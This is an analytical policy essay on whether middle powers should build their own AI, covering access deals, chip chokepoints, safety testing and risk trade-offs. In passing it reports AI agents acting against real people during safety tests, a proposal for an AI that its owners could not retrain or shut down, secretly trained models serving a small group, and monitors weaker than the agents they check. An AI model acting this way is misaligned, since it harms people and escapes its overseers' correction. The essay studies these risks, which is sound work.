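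Galileo began its first services in December 2016. Ordinary phones now combine it with GPS, which gives better positions in cities, where buildings block some of the satellites. When Galileo failed for about six days in July 2019, most users noticed nothing because their receivers relied on GPS. Private investors pulled out in 2007, and taxpayers had paid roughly €10 billion for the duplicate system by 2020. But public funding meant that Galileo did not need paying customers, so it never faced the pressure to export that arms makers did.

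Europe found it harder to agree with China. China had joined Galileo as a partner in 2003, but then built its own system, BeiDou, on frequencies that overlapped with Galileo's government signal. Galileo also led to a new exclusion when Britain, after voting to leave the EU, learned that it would lose its role in the secure signal. Britain set aside £92 million to plan its own system, but abandoned the project in 2020.

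### Selling models, and agreeing on standards

The economic pressure to export is even stronger for AI, because a developer can copy a finished model for almost nothing. Every foreign customer helps pay for training, although running the model still costs money. But the pressure depends on the size of the program. A government could pay for a cheap model like South Korea's Motif 3 without selling it to anyone. A $500 billion coalition would be much more like the Lavi, because it would depend on American hardware and might find too few customers for a model that competed with American ones.

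AI developers, unlike arms makers, can also give their product away. A government that wants influence or users more than income may publish a model's weights. Neither that government nor Washington can then deny the model to anyone, whereas Turkey can still refuse to sell an irresponsible buyer more drones or spare parts.

Nvidia's chips are the nearest equivalent of the Kfir's engine. Washington could allow their sale on the condition that buyers test their models or restrict who uses them. It would lose that influence over an ally that switched to Chinese chips, and even a strict condition on chips could not control copies of a published model. Whoever runs such a model has to provide the safeguards. Moonshot, for example, cannot force users of its Kimi K3 model to adopt them. Woodward and Rogoyski note that the company warns users that the model may make unexpected decisions on their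 behalf and advises them to set explicit limits on its behaviour.

Judging by Galileo, the owners of independent AI systems could still agree on some standards. Allied governments could use the same tests for dangerous capabilities, or require AI agents to identify themselves when they deal with each other online. Britain and the United States have already tested Kimi K3 together. As with satellite signals, each country would benefit from compatibility without handing over control.

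AI standards would be harder to check than satellite signals. An engineer with an antenna can confirm which frequencies a satellite uses, but an outsider can't tell whether a ministry has removed the safeguards from its private copy of a model. The 2004 agreement also required little restraint, because Europe did not have to make Galileo less accurate or deny the open signal to anyone. An agreement not to build or publish certain models would require much more. The timing may be easier to copy. Europe agreed to change its signal eighteen months before it launched its first test satellite, when changes were still fairly cheap, and a developer would have to accept common tests before it published a model.

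## Can AI of their own give middle powers a say over safety?

Shared tests for dangerous models are more trustworthy if someone outside the developer's country can run them. Supporters of sovereign AI say a state with capable AI of its own could do this. They say it could also press those leading in AI to slow down, keep its defences running if foreign suppliers cut it off, and help stop one government or company from dominating the rest. If they are right, these programs could make a catastrophe less likely even though each one adds a developer. But a state may get much of this influence without its own AI, for example from skilled testers or control over the machines that make chips.

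### Testing other countries' models

Britain has gone furthest with independent testing, although its government has never trained a frontier model. According to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026), the country's AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. Ten other countries, including France and Japan, have set up similar bodies. The institute's reports also let other governments check a developer's claims. For example, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (April 2026) confirmed that Anthropic's restricted model was much better than earlier ones at multi-step attacks on simulated networks.

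However, the institute has no legal power to make a company share a model, so it depends on goodwill. In September, Anthropic reportedly did not let it test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* notes that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. OpenAI had let it test GPT-6 Astra shortly before. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that, according to the Financial Times' sources, Anthropic's decision caused concern in the British government.

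A law might give Britain's AI Security Institute the right to test an American frontier model, which having a British one would not have done. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose model sold in Europe in order to evaluate it. Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, doubts that the Commission would enforce the Act once it became a real burden, because American developers could ask Washington to step in. Britain is relying on persuasion instead. In October, the institute offered in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) to help developers write common standards, but said it was not trying to impose any.

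The AI Security Institute stopped its most dangerous tests after accidents in its own testing, in which AI agents acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute was ready to resume most of its work by 1 October, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. Every country that wants to run such tests will need similar precautions.

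Middle powers can also do safety research without matching the frontier. LawZero, a nonprofit that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio launched in Montreal in 2025, is trying to build an AI that estimates how likely statements are to be true but has no goals of its own. Developers could use it to check an AI agent's planned actions and block harmful ones. Leicht calls LawZero a long shot as a route to the frontier, but a safety tool could be useful without being the most capable model, since American developers could adopt it if it worked. A more serious problem is that a checker much weaker than the agent may be unable to assess the agent's actions.

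A national model helps this kind of research most when its developers publish the training data, as the Swiss did with Apertus. Outsiders can then search the data for the source of a bad behaviour, even if the model is far behind the frontier. They can't do this with Claude or most open-weight models.

If a state wants AI to help defend it through a cut-off, it needs a model it can run. Leicht expects AI misuse to do some of its earliest and worst damage in middle powers, because their governments are slow to prepare and their rich populations attract criminals. But the state doesn't have to train the model itself. In Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), Leicht says open Chinese models will be "an attractive back-up" for some uses.

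### Would stronger middle powers make the world safer?

Forethought lists six advantages of strengthening middle powers, whether through AI or other means. The main one is that the world would not rely on a single political system. Forethought expects American companies to develop superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and imagines the United States then producing 99 percent of the world's output. If American democracy failed after that, no other country would be strong enough to resist. Many middle-power democracies seem more stable than the American one, so strengthening them might also mean more democracy overall.

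Middle powers would also have reasons to support democracy and competition in the United States, since they want a dependable ally and cheap AI from several companies. They could press the United States and China to pause or slow down. Different countries could try different ways of governing a society with very powerful AI. Forethought suggests that states bargaining with each other tend to appeal to norms that benefit everyone, which could lead to more ethical agreements.

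Forethought also lists four drawbacks. A world with more strong states may be more prone to war. Those states may race to develop dangerous technologies or to hand over power to misaligned AI. They may find it harder to control technologies that favour the attacker, such as biological weapons. And persuading middle powers to take superintelligence seriously could make it arrive sooner.

A country could provide most of these advantages while using imported AI. Forethought does not recommend that middle powers build frontier models, because catching up would be too hard. It thinks access to foreign models might be enough to keep them economically strong, because AI needs factories, workers and expertise to produce anything valuable, and most of these are outside the United States. If the United States refused its allies access, Forethought would have them turn to China.

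Forethought's fallback is to demand that American superintelligence refuse to attack other countries or interfere with their sovereignty. The United States could still become as rich as it liked. But the promise would be binding only if Americans could not retrain the AI, replace it or destroy its data centres. Forethought admits that Americans might find this insane. The arrangement would also deliberately create the loss of control that safety researchers fear.

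A weaker national model offers better protection against a dominant company than against a dominant state. If a ministry can switch from OpenAI to Mistral, OpenAI has less power to dictate prices and terms. But Mistral could not protect France from a United States that had superintelligence.

### Chokepoints in chipmaking

Middle powers have more control over the supplies needed to make AI chips than over the best models.

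| Supply | Main source | How soon a cut-off would hurt |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns on chips | Netherlands (ASML) | Slowly, unless ASML also stopped servicing the machines it has already sold |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | South Korea (SK Hynix and Samsung) | Within months, although the American company Micron also makes some |
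| Photoresist, a light-sensitive coating, and other special chemicals | Japan | Within months, because factories keep limited stocks |

Leicht would use these chokepoints to protect the $500 billion allied project. If Washington stopped Nvidia from selling chips to the project, the coalition would withhold EUV machines and raw materials, as well as memory if East Asian countries had joined. Leicht calls this threat a "coercion shield". It is aimed partly at Nvidia, which can't make its chips without these supplies and so would have a strong reason to lobby for the allies. The allies would also be asking for fairly little, since Washington would only have to allow sales to a project it probably expected to fail.

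The record of such threats is discouraging for American allies. The blogger guywj points out in *The Future's Not Set* that ASML's monopoly has given the Netherlands almost no leverage and has attracted more American pressure, because the United States can retaliate over security, finance and trade. Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that Washington might raise tariffs on unrelated goods or withhold intelligence, including over Ukraine. American negotiators have already linked separate issues in this way, bringing food standards into talks on a technology deal with Britain in December 2025.

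China has used a chokepoint more successfully. In October 2025 it announced sweeping limits on exports of rare earths, which manufacturers need for magnets and electronics. Within weeks the United States agreed to lower some tariffs and suspend a new export-control rule. But unlike Japan and much of Europe, China does not rely on American troops for its defence.

Several allies acting together might do better than the Netherlands did alone. The same blogger proposes that they pool their chokepoints and bargain for access before spending anything on a frontier model. If the coalition fell apart at that stage, they would have learned that a $500 billion joint project would probably have fallen apart too, without having spent the money. This order is sensible, but the coalition might well fall apart. Nagy's *Why Defection Undermines Coalition Against U.S. Economic Pressure* describes how Japan,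 South Korea, Australia and Canada failed to coordinate against President Trump's tariff threats. Washington can offer good terms to the first country that leaves, so each has a reason to leave before the others do.

Middle powers can make any of these threats without a national model. An allied frontier project might even reduce its members' influence over safety, because they would be using their strongest threat to maintain their supply of chips. They could hardly use it again to demand a slowdown, particularly while they were trying to catch up.

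### A coalition against superintelligence

Conjecture, a British AI company, and ControlAI, a campaign group, want middle powers to use economic pressure to prevent superintelligence. In *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, they propose a treaty that could start without the United States or China. It would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population, so they would not have to confront a superpower while they were too few to have much effect.

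The treaty is meant to bring countries into a separate system of limits and inspections, such as the one in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft from the American research institute MIRI. That draft would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until people knew how to make it safe.

The coalition's members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the treaty, and imports of AI services from them. If a country crossed agreed red lines in its AI research, the members would respond together, first with tighter export controls, then with targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right to self-defence against dangerous research, as if it were an armed attack. Setting the penalties in advance would make them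 predictable, and acting together would spread any retaliation across the group.

Conjecture and ControlAI argue that the alternative, a "Vassal's Wager" on a superpower's goodwill, is worse because the superpower could also lose control of superintelligence. They do not expect a stable balance like the one between nuclear states, because a country that automated AI research could keep extending its lead. Their earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, adds that middle powers will lose diplomatic leverage as companies in the superpowers automate the economy, so middle powers should act early. As the coalition grew, countries would lose more by staying out, and eventually one superpower might join to isolate the other.

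The population threshold would be much harder to reach than the economic one. The European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada, South Korea and Australia together produce about 30 percent of the world's GDP but have about 9 percent of its people. Adding India would raise their share of the population above 20 percent, but India has just joined an American-led technology coalition. Without India, they would need several countries as large as Brazil or Indonesia, where governments tend to see catastrophic AI risk as remote.

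MIRI argues that a partial coalition can still work if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. The argument is more convincing for a coalition that includes the United States. Middle powers control important supplies for chipmaking, but American companies design most AI chips and own the largest clouds.

Leicht praises Conjecture and ControlAI for being honest about what stopping superintelligence would take, but calls their plan "an outright impossible sell". Governments could not easily back out, and each would gain a lot by defecting. Leicht thinks the plan could do harm just by becoming well known. Americans would be offended by a foreign attempt to regulate their companies, and middle-power governments would stop listening to advisers who wanted them to sacrifice national interests for a global mission. Leicht would rather safety advocates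 helped these countries prepare for misuse and economic disruption. A stronger middle power might later have some influence over AI development.

One of the plan's drafters conceded in an online discussion that the first version did too little about defection, and suggested very heavy penalties for members that leave. Such penalties could also discourage governments from joining. The drafter argued more convincingly that Washington would struggle to buy off leaders who believed that even the best outcome of superintelligence was permanent American rule. That is plausible, but few leaders now hold that belief.

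Sanctions might also come too late. Conjecture and ControlAI admit that a superpower might accept complete isolation for a chance at total victory if it thought it was close to superintelligence. The coalition would then have to give up or use force, and an attack on American or Chinese data centres could start a major war.

### Success could invite sabotage

An allied project that reached the frontier could become a target. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines a forecast by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that states will use cyberattacks, or even strikes on data centres and power stations, to stop a rival from developing superintelligence alone. The forecast is about great powers, but Russia or China would have the same reason to fear a European superintelligence. The United States might too, although it could stop an ally more easily, for example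 by withholding chips.

A fast follower is a less obvious target, but it could still provoke the United States by publishing its models. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that if it stayed four months behind the frontier, American defenders would have only four months to prepare before every terrorist had the same dangerous capability. American companies would also have only four months to sell an exclusive model.

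Leaving middle powers without good AI also has dangers. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht warns that countries with no stake in AI might try to slow it down by restricting ASML's exports, or even by sabotaging data centres. Either a modest national program or dependable imports could make this less tempting.

### Did Mistral weaken France's support for regulation?

A government that builds up a national AI company may lose interest in limiting AI. The best evidence comes from the negotiations over the EU's AI Act in 2023, when France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models. According to Corporate Europe Observatory (2024), which campaigns against corporate lobbying, Mistral's adviser Cédric O said in 2022, while still in government, that "we need more regulation". A year later he helped to start an open letter warning that the Act would jeopardise Europe's "technological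 sovereignty".

French policy closely matched Mistral's arguments. On 16 November 2023, Willison (2023) quoted Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, as saying that governments should regulate how people use AI models, just as they ban malware rather than the programming language C. The next day, President Macron said that the law should regulate "the uses, rather than the technologies themselves", according to Manila Bulletin's *France's Macron warns against 'punitive' AI regulation* (2023).

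Italy, France and Germany also attributed the risks to applications of AI in their joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They opposed "un-tested norms" for models like Mistral's and a stricter tier of rules for some of them. Under their proposal, developers would instead have to publish a model card describing each model's abilities, limits and security tests.

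Mistral was not the only influence. Aleph Alpha, its German counterpart, met German ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023, and had also argued for regulating applications instead of models. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI lobbied against strict rules as well. Italy signed the paper even though it had no comparable company to protect. But according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, France and Germany openly argued that the Act would hurt companies like Mistral. *Taxonomy to Regulation* (2024) concludes that the three governments acted "essentially to protect" Aleph Alpha and Mistral, which was then only seven months old.

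Observers disagree about who won. Agence Europe, a news service, reported in December that the European Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed, while Corporate Europe Observatory thinks the three governments largely succeeded. The final Act includes binding rules and a stricter tier for the most powerful models. But the Parliament lost most of the obligations it had wanted for every model, and at the time only GPT-4 was large enough for the stricter tier. Mensch called the result "perfectly manageable". Macron still complained that Europe might end up regulating "things that we no longer produce or invent" (Brussels Signal (2023)).

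Later negotiations suggest that a national champion is only one of several influences on a government's position. When EU governments discussed simplifying the Act, France was among those that wanted companies to remain mainly responsible for teaching their staff about AI, Agence Europe reported. In 2026 the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, pushed for lighter rules on industrial AI, according to The EU AI Act Newsletter's *Trilogue Breakdown*. Lighter rules of this kind would benefit manufacturers that use AI more than companies that develop general-purpose models.

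The conflict of interest would be much greater for Leicht's allied project. Governments would provide most of the money, own the company and hope to sell shares in it later. Their treasuries would lose money if a safety rule delayed a release, so they might need a separate body, with no stake in the project, to decide when a model was safe enough.

The history of nuclear arms control shows that owning a dangerous technology can make a state more or less willing to limit it. Ireland had no nuclear weapons when it proposed the 1961 United Nations resolution that led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Britain's bomb helped it become one of the three countries that negotiated the 1963 ban on atmospheric nuclear tests, which Prime Minister Harold Macmillan had long supported. France, which also had nuclear weapons by then, refused to sign and continued atmospheric tests until 1974.

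## Which arrangement would meet allies' need for access at the least risk?

Allies can lose access to AI if suppliers raise prices as a software company might, limit supply as OPEC does with oil, or cut customers off as Russia has, comparisons Leicht draws in *Import Imperatives*. A government can deal with high prices by staying free to switch developers. Limits on supply are harder to prevent, since a company can always blame a shortage of chips, but contracts with suppliers in several countries help. The danger of a complete cut-off is the main reason to want stronger protection. Five arrangements offer some protection against a cut-off, but their effects on catastrophic risk are very different.

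### Separate national frontier projects

If each ally trained its own frontier model, none would need an American company's permission to use one. Hardly anyone who has estimated the cost recommends this. Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* that no middle power could sustain such a program alone without something like a wartime economy. According to their figures, in October 2025 the six G7 countries other than the United States together had AI chips equivalent to 79,000 Nvidia H100s, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States. On average, each had just over 1 percent of the American total.

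A national project still depends on Washington allowing chip sales, though it doesn't need a promise of access to models. The most likely failure is that several governments each pay for a model that never reaches the frontier. Success would be more dangerous, because in most formal models of AI races, adding serious competitors makes a disaster more likely.

### One joint allied project

Allies could pool their resources to avoid paying for the same work several times. Abecassis, Bengio and colleagues propose a partnership that would bring enough good researchers together at a few core sites and place extra computing power in other member countries. As at CERN, the European physics laboratory, members could contribute money, chips, data or staff and receive rights to the results in proportion. Governments would oversee the project but let its managers make quick decisions. It would specialise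 in reliable AI, partly to attract researchers who are unhappy with how private companies develop it.

Leicht's estimate of $500 billion is probably closer to the cost of staying at the frontier than the much lower figures from Abecassis and colleagues, who project that in 2028 the leading computing cluster will cost about $20.6 billion and the leading training run $6.6 billion. Those figures cover one cluster and one run, whereas Leicht counts all the computing power that a frontier laboratory needs. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge that a company may carry out several such projects a year. They also note that Anthropic's chief executive expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, while they projected $1.1 billion for that year. The European Union's five planned "gigafactories" would hold about 500,000 chips between them, a sixth of Leicht's three million.

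They are also optimistic about recruitment, because 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes people who moved to California long ago, so it is weak evidence that many would leave.

Members could count on access to the model because they would own it. Abecassis and colleagues add that governments with different interests would struggle to agree on withholding it from others. That difficulty would help protect access, but it could make the arrangement less safe if the model turned out to be dangerous.

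The project could fail if Washington stopped the chip sales or if members dropped out. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that members should therefore hand over all their money on the first day, with no way of getting it back. Leicht guessed that a six-month delay would add at least $100 billion to the cost. Leicht does not favour starting yet, but might if governments became willing to pay and the United States blocked deals giving allies access to its models.

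### Is one project safer than several?

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers how moving all Western work on AGI into a single project with close ties to the US government would affect racing, security and the concentration of power.

Western companies would no longer race each other, although teams within the project might. But competition also has benefits, because rivals examine each other's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. The effect on the race with China is unclear. Combining the companies' chips could give the United States a longer lead, and so more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage, but China might respond by merging its own projects and speeding up.

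A single project would have fewer security systems to protect and more help from the government. But it would also be a more tempting target, so spies might attack it earlier and harder. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects would.

Forethought worries most that a single project would concentrate power. Without competitors, the project would have less reason to sell its best models, and few outsiders would have the expertise to notice if someone had secretly trained the models to serve a small group. Legal limits would help, but a project that had become powerful enough might ignore them. Forethought tentatively guesses that one project would be worse than several, though it warns against being confident either way.

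An allied project, by contrast, would replace only the allies' separate efforts. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would still be racing, and an allied competitor close behind them would shorten the lead that Forethought hopes the United States could use to slow down. But the project would also create a centre of power outside Washington, so Forethought's concern about power is an argument for an independent allied project and against joining an American one.

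In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes that the United States lead an AI partnership with its allies and private companies. The partnership would eventually absorb the remaining projects. Allies would have much less reason to fear losing their chips, but they would have to rely on their influence within the partnership, with few competitors left outside it.

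### Access in return for data centres or supplies

American AI companies need more places to run their models. Leicht suggests that an ally offer about a gigawatt of data-centre capacity within one to two years in return for "access parity", under which any model on general sale in the United States would also be on sale in the host country. Allies could also bargain with supplies such as memory chips. Forethought proposes that allies bargain with the help the United States needs from them to compete with China, but admits that it would be hard to make sure the allies were rewarded.

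Leicht would rather allies made these deals with companies than with Washington, because a government can abandon an agreement on AI over an unrelated dispute. A company that invested billions of dollars in a foreign data centre would have a reason to lobby against restrictions on the host country. The host could also threaten to cut off the data centre's electricity, which an ordinary customer can't do. A credible guarantee of access might discourage allies from starting frontier projects, as American protection seems to have discouraged some from starting nuclear weapons programs.

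The main weakness is that a company can't guarantee access that its government may forbid. *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Tom Reed, who interviewed Leicht for 80,000 Hours, cited a Wired report that the Fable controls were partly a reaction to Anthropic giving Mythos to SK Telecom, a South Korean company that officials said had ties to China. If that is right, giving more foreign companies access could lead to new restrictions.

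Leicht replied that the Fable shutdown would not have broken a parity agreement, since Americans lost the model too. But the order itself applied only to foreigners, so a company able to check its users' nationality might obey a similar order by cutting off only foreign users. Leicht accepts that a data centre would not be enough to give an ally access to restricted models such as Mythos. The ally would also have to meet security standards, which Washington would probably set and which would cover ties to China.

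*"Middle Power Leverage" is Vassalage with Better Branding* (Caffarra, 2026) rejects the whole approach, arguing that Europe would be offering American companies permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks and would become more dependent on them as a result. This objection is strong against a country that relies on one company's models, but weaker against one that also keeps a substitute.

### What allies have agreed so far

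Allies' deals with the United States have mainly covered chips and buildings. When Leicht spoke to 80,000 Hours during the Fable shutdown, none of the data-centre deals included access parity.

| Ally | What it offered or accepted | What it was to receive | Main gap or setback |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | American export conditions and limits on cooperation with China | American chips and a framework for a five-gigawatt AI campus | No access parity |
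| Britain | Data centres, as part of the Technology Prosperity Deal | Closer technological cooperation | The deal stalled, and OpenAI backed out of its part, citing copyright rules and energy prices |
| Norway | A site for an OpenAI data centre | Investment and computing capacity | OpenAI partly withdrew and Microsoft took over |
| Fifteen partner countries | No payment in data centres or supplies that Anthropic announced | Mythos for some governments and institutions | Washington cut off access within two weeks |

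Woodward and Rogoyski believe the UAE made concessions in exchange for its close relationship with the American industry. In June 2026 the G7's leaders discussed a plan to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models for cyber defence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*. They had not signed an agreement.

Britain's AI Security Institute has had a different kind of access, testing models before their release, but this too has depended on Washington. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until the US government had reviewed them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the explanation was "because they're American companies". Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, reports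 that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 because of the request.

The administration reversed its decision in October after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. According to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), companies can now share models with the institute without getting into trouble with the administration. The change does not require them to share. Quiet lobbying restored access within weeks, which is encouraging for close allies, but a country with less influence in Washington could not count on the same result.

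### Inference sovereignty with open-weight models

A government could instead run published models on hardware it controls. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend this as part of a strategy that also includes access agreements. They estimate that the infrastructure would cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and that adapting a model would cost less than $10 million. The adaptation estimate looks low, given that Thomson Reuters spent $40 million. Independent testing would add tens of millions a year. Even so, the total would be a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier project.

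A ministry that has stored a model's weights doesn't need a supplier's promise of access, because nobody can withdraw the file. Leicht argues that a country can't stockpile AI capability. It can stockpile weights and the chips to run them, but both gradually fall behind. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an older model as "a floor, not parity". An older model is still useful, because much daily cyber defence work, such as sorting through logs and deciding which flaws to fix first, doesn't require the best model.

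The arrangement could fail if good new models were no longer available. In July 2026, after reports that Washington might restrict Chinese open-weight models, an association representing 179 founders and companies wrote to officials to defend American developers' access to them. Two days later, a coalition that included Microsoft and Nvidia argued publicly that defenders need open models as capable as the ones attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week.

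If the United States also restricted its allies' use of Chinese models, the same government could cut an ally off from both its main supply and its substitute. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise countries to keep lawful copies of the weights and the hardware to run them. Licences can also limit how countries use a model. Abecassis and colleagues note that Meta's licence for its Llama models prohibits most military uses.

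Running a public model gives attackers nothing new, but a ministry could add to the danger if it improved the model's hacking skills and published the result.

### Access that depends on safety rules

Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement would let countries buy large numbers of advanced AI chips only if they followed shared safety rules. It copies the Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only to countries that comply with international safeguards. An International AI Agency would help set the rules and check compliance. Governments would require developers to assess the risks of large training runs in advance, protect their models from theft and let outsiders test them.

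Belfield sets out four phases:

1. Every advanced chip gets a unique identity, and companies report each transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies, including Nvidia and Microsoft, would be enough to begin.
2. Suppliers record who is responsible for each chip, and auditors make random checks.
3. Manufacturers build in security features, which could reveal a chip's location or limit how many chips can work together.
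4. Members stop selling large quantities of chips to countries that do not take part in the agency.

Countries would have a continuing reason to comply, because chips become outdated quickly and a country that broke the rules would lose access to the next generation. The agreement could start with the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, which control the main steps in chipmaking. Middle powers would therefore help write the rules, which they don't do for American export controls.

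Belfield recognises that the agreement would encourage smuggling, attempts to do more with fewer chips, and the development of rival chip industries. It could also cause resentment, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty has, by letting only some countries have a dangerous technology. The UAE and Saudi Arabia might object if they could no longer buy the chips they wanted. China would probably see the agreement as hostile, though Belfield points out that existing controls deny it advanced chips and that the agreement would give it a way to regain access.

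A harder problem is that Belfield assumes dangerous models will keep needing enormous computing power. An agreement aimed at the largest data centres might miss a project as small as Mistral's Large 4.

The agreement would also guarantee less than allies want, because a country could follow every rule, receive its chips and still lose access to Fable. Allies would need a second promise that countries in good standing could also buy American models, except in emergencies. Washington would have to accept limits on its discretion, and its record is not encouraging. The diffusion rule offered a simple version of this bargain, and the next administration abandoned it within months.

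It could also take too long. The international nuclear agency did not agree on its model for inspections until thirteen years after its founding.

### Which arrangement suits which future?

Winter-Levy argues that a middle power's best strategy depends on how fast frontier AI improves and on the size of the "frontier premium", the gap between the best systems and open or otherwise cheap alternatives. These two factors produce four possible worlds. The most dangerous for allies, "Chokepoint World", combines fast progress with a large gap, which would give the United States both the means and the motive to restrict access to its best models.

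| Speed of progress | Gap | Arrangement that makes most sense |
|---|---|---|
| Fast | Large | Access guarantees backed by control of essential supplies, with a joint project as a last resort |
| Slow | Large | Access guarantees, and time to negotiate safety conditions |
| Fast | Small | Inference sovereignty with frequent new models, and shared safety rules because dangerous abilities would spread quickly |
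| Slow | Small | Inference sovereignty and ordinary purchases of American AI |

For Chokepoint World, Winter-Levy suggests that some middle powers seek a position in the supply chain that would make the United States reluctant to cut them off. Such a position would be useful in almost every future. A joint frontier project makes most sense in the same world, but would also be hardest to build there, because the leaders would be pulling ahead fastest and the United States would be most protective of its chips.

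If progress is slow and the gap is small, a frontier project would waste money. Allies would gain more from using AI in their governments and industries, which Leicht and Ball consider the race that middle powers can win.

Whether a government needs the best closed models can depend on the task. An open-weight model may be good enough for translating documents, while the best closed models are still far ahead at writing exploits. Allies could therefore run routine services on their own hardware now and save their bargaining power for cyber defence and other work that needs the best models.

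### Comparing the risks

The table shows estimates of how each arrangement would change catastrophic risk through the six channels. The baseline is the present situation, in which most allies buy American AI without a guarantee and some run modest programs of their own.

| Channel | Separate frontier projects | Joint project | Access guarantee | Inference sovereignty | Conditional access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
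| Number of developers | Much higher risk | Higher | Slightly lower | Little change | Lower |
| Care each developer takes | Higher | Disputed | Little change | Slightly higher | Lower |
| Spread of capabilities | Higher | Disputed | Slightly higher | Little change | Slightly lower |
| Pace of the leaders | Higher | Higher | Disputed | Little change | Little change |
| Bargaining power of outsiders | Disputed | Disputed | Little change | Slightly lower | Little change |
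| Distribution of power | Lower | Lower | Slightly higher | Little change | Disputed |

Inference sovereignty adds the least risk, but it can't give allies the best models. Adding an access guarantee would give them those models in normal times and leave them with a usable substitute if the guarantee failed. Conditional access would reduce risk the most, but nobody has tried it on the scale Belfield proposes. Two allies could start with a smaller version by writing shared testing and security rules into an access contract.

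How careful the joint project would be is disputed. Abecassis and colleagues expect it to be more responsible than private laboratories because it would have no shareholders demanding quick profits, but its member governments would want a return on their spending.

A joint project's effect on the spread of capabilities would depend on whether its members licensed the models, ran them centrally or published them, a choice Abecassis and colleagues leave to the members. A joint project that published a frontier model could do more damage by spreading capabilities than several separate projects that kept their models secret. Even a secret model would be a major target for spies, and Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, says the leading companies can't stop hostile states from stealing their models.

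An access guarantee might speed up the leading companies, because data centres abroad could serve their customers and free up chips in the United States for research. The effect would be small if the companies would otherwise build the same capacity elsewhere. It would be larger if local opposition or a lack of electricity was limiting what they could build at home. Leicht thinks they would accept such deals partly because of these limits.

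A successful frontier project would put its owners in a stronger position to demand safety measures, unless they had already used up their leverage over chipmaking supplies or no longer wanted limits themselves. If there were several separate projects, their owners would also have to agree on what to demand.

Conditional access could concentrate power or restrain it. If the United States enforced rules on others that it ignored itself, the agreement would strengthen its control over who can develop AI. If American companies had to accept the same inspections as everyone else, other governments would learn more about the most powerful models and could object before their release. The other members could press for equal treatment by threatening to withhold chipmaking supplies, but they would have to do so before the rules took effect, while Washington still needed their agreement.
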